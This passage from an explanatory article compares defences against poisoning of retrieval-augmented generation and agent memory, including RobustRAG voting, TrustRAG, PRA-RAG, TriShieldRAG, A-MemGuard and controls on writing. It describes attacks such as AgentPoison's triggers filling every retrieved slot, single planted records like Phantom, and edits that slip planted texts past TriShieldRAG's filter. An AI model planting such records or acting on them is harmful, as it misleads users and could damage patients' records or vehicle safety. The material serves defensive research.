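| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

If every clean record supports the correct answer, the vote withstands two planted records and fails at three. If only one does, a single planted record forces a tie. The second case is common. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their questions from Natural Questions, only one of the top five retrieved texts was correct.

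The guarantee follows from the same count. If m of the k retrieved records are planted, the other k − m are clean. When the leading answer among the clean records is more than m votes ahead of the next one, the planted records can't change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The guarantee therefore requires an upper limit on m and enough clean records that support the right answer. Calculating it also requires a clean set of results and the correct answer, so an operator can measure robustness on test questions but can't check whether a live answer is safe.

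Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing any records. With the published settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of ten answers but only one of five, so at k = 5 the filter removes nothing unless the operator sets a stricter threshold. A second version has the model read each record separately, adds up the resulting probabilities for each possible next token, and usually picks the token with the highest total.

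Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on the top ten results from Google Search, one of them planted. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. Actual attacks succeeded far less often than the guarantee allows. On short-answer questions, prompt injections and PoisonedRAG's texts, neither of which used a trigger, succeeded in 37% to 97% of cases without the defence and at most 15% with it. The defence reduced accuracy without an attack by seven points in one setting and by little or nothing in most others, and answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

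### When a trigger fills all the places

A limit on m is reasonable for web search, where an attacker can't easily control most of the top results. AgentPoison's trigger is meant to get past such a limit. When it succeeds by Chen and colleagues' strict criterion, every retrieved record is planted, so the attacker wins the vote unanimously.

The attacker needs at least k planted records to fill all k retrieved places, and more than k/2 to outvote clean records that all support the right action. With k = 5, the 20 records planted in AgentPoison's driving test would be more than enough, but the two in its health test would be outvoted 3–2 if the three remaining clean records all led to the right action.

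An attack that plants a single record, such as Phantom or MemPoison, gets only one vote. Voting should therefore stop Phantom if the store holds several good passages about, say, Netflix. It helps less in agent memory. In the earlier example, only the planted record mentions the invented town of Corvane. If the user later asks about trains from Corvane, the model answers "I don't know" for each clean record, so the planted record's answer wins with the only vote.

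The operator could require at least two votes, but this would also discard every genuine fact that the memory holds only once. In selective memories such as Mem0, which merge duplicates, that would be most genuine facts. Voting also can't help when k = 1, the setting of MemPoison's main tests, because only one record is retrieved.

Answering from each record separately also works poorly for some tasks. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine facts from several passages to later work, and they didn't test agents that write code or call tools. RobustRAG can put several records in each group, and groups of three removed the seven-point loss of accuracy. But groups of two turn five records into only three votes, so two planted records in different groups would decide the majority.

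### Four defences against three triggered attacks

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests RobustRAG, the clustering defence TrustRAG, and two other defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, on triggered attacks. InstructRAG has the model separate useful texts from misleading ones, and AstuteRAG compares the texts with the model's internal knowledge. The table gives results on Natural Questions with five retrieved texts and GPT-4o-mini. Each pair shows the attack's success rate followed by the share of questions answered correctly. The triggered attacks are meant to make the model refuse, while PoisonedRAG, which has no trigger, is meant to produce a false answer.

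| Defence | AgentPoison | BadRAG | Phantom | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 1% | 35 / 65% | 0 / 99% | 62 / 27% |
| InstructRAG | 4 / 71% | 15 / 84% | 0 / 98% | 57 / 39% |
| RobustRAG | 49 / 40% | 30 / 67% | 14 / 84% | 31 / 43% |
| AstuteRAG | 8 / 67% | 1 / 90% | 0 / 95% | 58 / 39% |
| TrustRAG | 2 / 67% | 1 / 80% | 0 / 82% | 5 / 68% |

The encouraging results in the AgentPoison column must come from GPT-4o-mini's training, because all five retrieved texts were planted. That training covers many of the answers in Natural Questions, but it would not include a patient's last blood test. On private records, a defence that rejects every retrieved text leaves the model without the information it needs to answer, which is the outcome an attacker seeking refusals wants.

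RobustRAG reduced AgentPoison's success by only half. It discards the "I don't know" answers that planted texts cause. When all five retrieved texts are planted, no other answers remain, and the model has to respond without evidence.

Phantom failed even without a defence, so its column again shows how much each defence reduces performance. RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 15 points, nearly as much as TrustRAG, and caused refusals in 14% of cases. It lost more accuracy here than in its own tests, probably because k was smaller and correct texts were scarce.

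The last column suggests that these results depend on the payload. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped most refusals but hardly reduced PoisonedRAG's false answers. A triggered attack that planted false answers might work just as well against them. Only TrustRAG, of the four, held both kinds of attack to 5% or less.

### PRA-RAG: a guarantee about embeddings

Two papers from July 2026 extend the idea. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that doesn't require a separate model run for each record. The method retrieves eight records and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the embeddings within each group and selects the group that lies closest to more than half of the others. The language model then receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings.

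The method assumes that most groups contain no planted record. For K retrieved records, m of them planted, and groups of size n, this means:

C(K − m, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 8 and n = 3, one planted record leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20. PRA-RAG therefore tolerates one planted record in eight, while a simple vote among eight helpful records would tolerate three. The "20% poisoning rate" in the main tests is 20% of eight, rounded down to one record.

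The guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which planted records can shift the averaged embedding, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. In the main tests under attack, the average limit ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees (0.84 to 2.34 radians). Embeddings of unrelated texts are often about 90 degrees apart, so many of these limits would permit a complete change of subject. To ensure that the selected group is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume that groups with a planted record lie apart from the clean ones.

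In practice the method did better than its guarantee. In one test with 20 retrieved records, four of them planted, 560 of the 1,140 possible groups of three contained no planted record. That is just under half, yet the attack succeeded in at most 2% of cases. The next table compares defences against PoisonedRAG in the main setup, which uses Natural Questions and one planted record among eight.

| Defence | Mistral-7B, attack success | Mistral-7B, accuracy without attack | Vicuna-7B, attack success | Vicuna-7B, accuracy without attack |
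|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 61% | 45% | 67% |
| RobustRAG | 9% | 67% | 8% | 48% |
| TrustRAG | 3% | 65% | 6% | 51% |
| PRA-RAG | 1% | 60% | 1% | 53% |

With Vicuna, all three defences lowered accuracy by at least 14 points. On HotpotQA with Mistral, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate to 3% but answered only 37% of questions correctly under attack. RobustRAG had a higher attack success rate, 24%, but answered 56% correctly.

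PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Retrieving 16 records instead of eight raised PRA-RAG's time to 68 seconds, but sampling 200 groups instead of testing them all reduced it to 11 seconds. The timing comparison doesn't include TrustRAG or the undefended system. None of the four attacks in the paper uses a trigger. PRA-RAG should easily exclude one isolated poisoned record, but if a trigger causes poisoned records to fill all eight places, there are no clean groups to find.

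### TriShieldRAG's blind spot

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and then showed how it fails. The first layer screens documents before they enter the store. The second ranks retrieved documents by source, relevance and how many words they share with the other results. The third gives the remaining documents to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) and takes a majority vote.

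The three layers reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG's published texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a first-layer rule that flags documents repeating the target question word for word. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question from each planted text and gave it an ordinary title. All 500 texts passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%.

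They also fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the models read:

| Planted texts among five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| Average agreement among models | 94% | 92% | 90% | 84% | 84% | 96% |

The models agreed most when the answer was almost always wrong. They came from different companies but read the same documents, so the same planted texts misled them all. RobustRAG's votes are more independent because each comes from a different record.

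The second layer had the same weakness. Planted texts that support one claim tend to repeat each other's words, so a score that rewards shared words can favour them. On Natural Questions, the score began to favour planted texts when they made up only 21% of the results.

The defence needs three model calls per question. If the models disagree, it discards the least trusted documents and makes three more calls. With no attack under way, this removed a clean document for 11 of 100 questions. Mohanty and colleagues didn't test triggered attacks but expect BadRAG and TrojanRAG to reach the later layers too, since neither depends on a copied question. A store in which AgentPoison fills every place would correspond to the last column of the table.

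### Checking one memory against others

*A-MemGuard* (2025) applies a consensus check to agent memory, because a planted memory may look harmless alone and do damage only in a certain context. The agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory and drops any memory that leads to reasoning at odds with the consensus. It saves these failures as lessons in a second memory, which it consults before later actions.

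Like voting, the check works only when a majority of the memories are good. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, it works against attacks that plant few entries but fails when an attacker plants enough consistent ones to form the consensus. AgentPoison's truthful driving examples would pass for this reason, since stopping is the consensus when every retrieved example ends in a stop.

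A consensus check needs more than one retrieved memory. *MemForm*, which tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when only one memory is retrieved, instead of treating that memory as safe. The check might also discard a genuine memory that departs from the consensus because it records an exception, such as a patient who can't take the usual drug.

Liu and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison, a triggered attack. Gowda notes that A-MemGuard adds overhead to every query, and that this overhead grows with k, the number of retrieved memories, because each memory needs its own reasoning. Gowda's own detector, MEMSAD, instead checks each record once, before storage, in about 2 milliseconds.

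### Controls on writing

Voting and consensus checks work only if few planted records reach the prompt. Controls on writing to the store can help keep that number low, and each makes a different assumption that attackers rely on false.

The most direct control is to restrict who can add records. Phantom's attacker needs to get a file into the index, and AgentPoison's needs write access to the store. An assistant that indexes only folders chosen by the user would ignore Phantom's spam attachment, but it couldn't answer questions about the user's email. A company that replaces Wikipedia with its own reviewed documents loses coverage and has to keep those documents up to date.

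*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps an agent's memory on the user's own machine, where no remote agent can write to it unless the user starts the action. This removes one route that Chen and colleagues suggest for AgentPoison, a dishonest host. The agent can still read a hostile web page and save what it finds. Access rules also don't stop EvolvAttack, in which the backdoored model writes the payload into its own memory.

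Giving each user a separate memory removes the shared store that Dong and colleagues' attack depends on, but it doesn't stop an attacker who gets a sentence into the victim's own conversation. The agent also can no longer learn from other users' solved cases, which matters for a system like EHRAgent.

Origin labels let a system keep records from outside sources but give them less influence. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks a record's source and permitted scope when an agent stores it, retrieves it or passes it to another agent. SENTINEL, the defence in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, adapts security engineers' methods for tracking untrusted data through a computer. Tracking matters most in selective memory, where the system may merge a fact from a web page with one from the user. The result should keep the less trusted label, or the merge would hide the planted fact's untrusted origin.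 Over time, though, this rule could leave much of the memory with low trust.

Labels help only if attackers can't choose them. TriShieldRAG's second layer calculates trust as:

trust = 0.45 · source + 0.35 · shared words + 0.20 · relevance

and drops documents that score below 0.35. A fully trusted source contributes 0.45, so the layer can never drop a document with that label, even a planted one. In the experiments, every planted text carried the label "POISONED", which cut its source score to 0.1. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the operator has already identified the attacker's documents.

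They also suggest limiting how many retrieved records may come from one source. With a limit of one, AgentPoison's attacker could no longer fill five places from a single account and would need at least three accounts to win a vote against two helpful clean records. The system would lose useful results whenever one source is the best on a subject, and the limit would not affect an attack that uses only one record. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) addresses attackers who control several accounts by looking for signs of coordination in the records' metadata, but a single planted record would show no such signs.

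The last option is to review each record before storing it, so that an attacker can't assume everything that reaches the system will be stored. But the reviewer has to recognize the payload, and AgentPoison's truthful driving examples are harder to recognize than its altered health records. The result also depends on which model decides what to store, as in the Hermes Agent test.

Reviewing memories again at retrieval can catch attacks that a review before storage missed. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system called MilaMem on 360 attacks of six types. Planted memories influenced 60% of its answers without review and 11.4% (41 successful attacks) when a language model screened memories both before storage and after retrieval.

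*Before It Persists* shows that a strict review can make agents less useful. In one test, its method for agents that store text and images kept out every planted entry, but the agents completed 46.0% of their ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 64.2% with a defence that acts only at retrieval. In a wider test on web browsing, a lighter version cut the share of attacks that reached memory from 25.5% to 3.7%, but the retrieval attack rate fell only from 56.4% to 36.9%. The few records that pass the review can evidently still do much of the damage, as expected when a single record can be retrieved for many queries.

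An operator can also restrict what the agent may do after retrieval. A health agent with read-only access to the database can't delete a patient's data, whatever records it retrieves. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, and the restriction works even if every retrieved record is planted. However, the agent also can't correct or remove records for legitimate reasons unless a person approves each change. The driving agent is harder to protect this way because a car must be able to stop suddenly.
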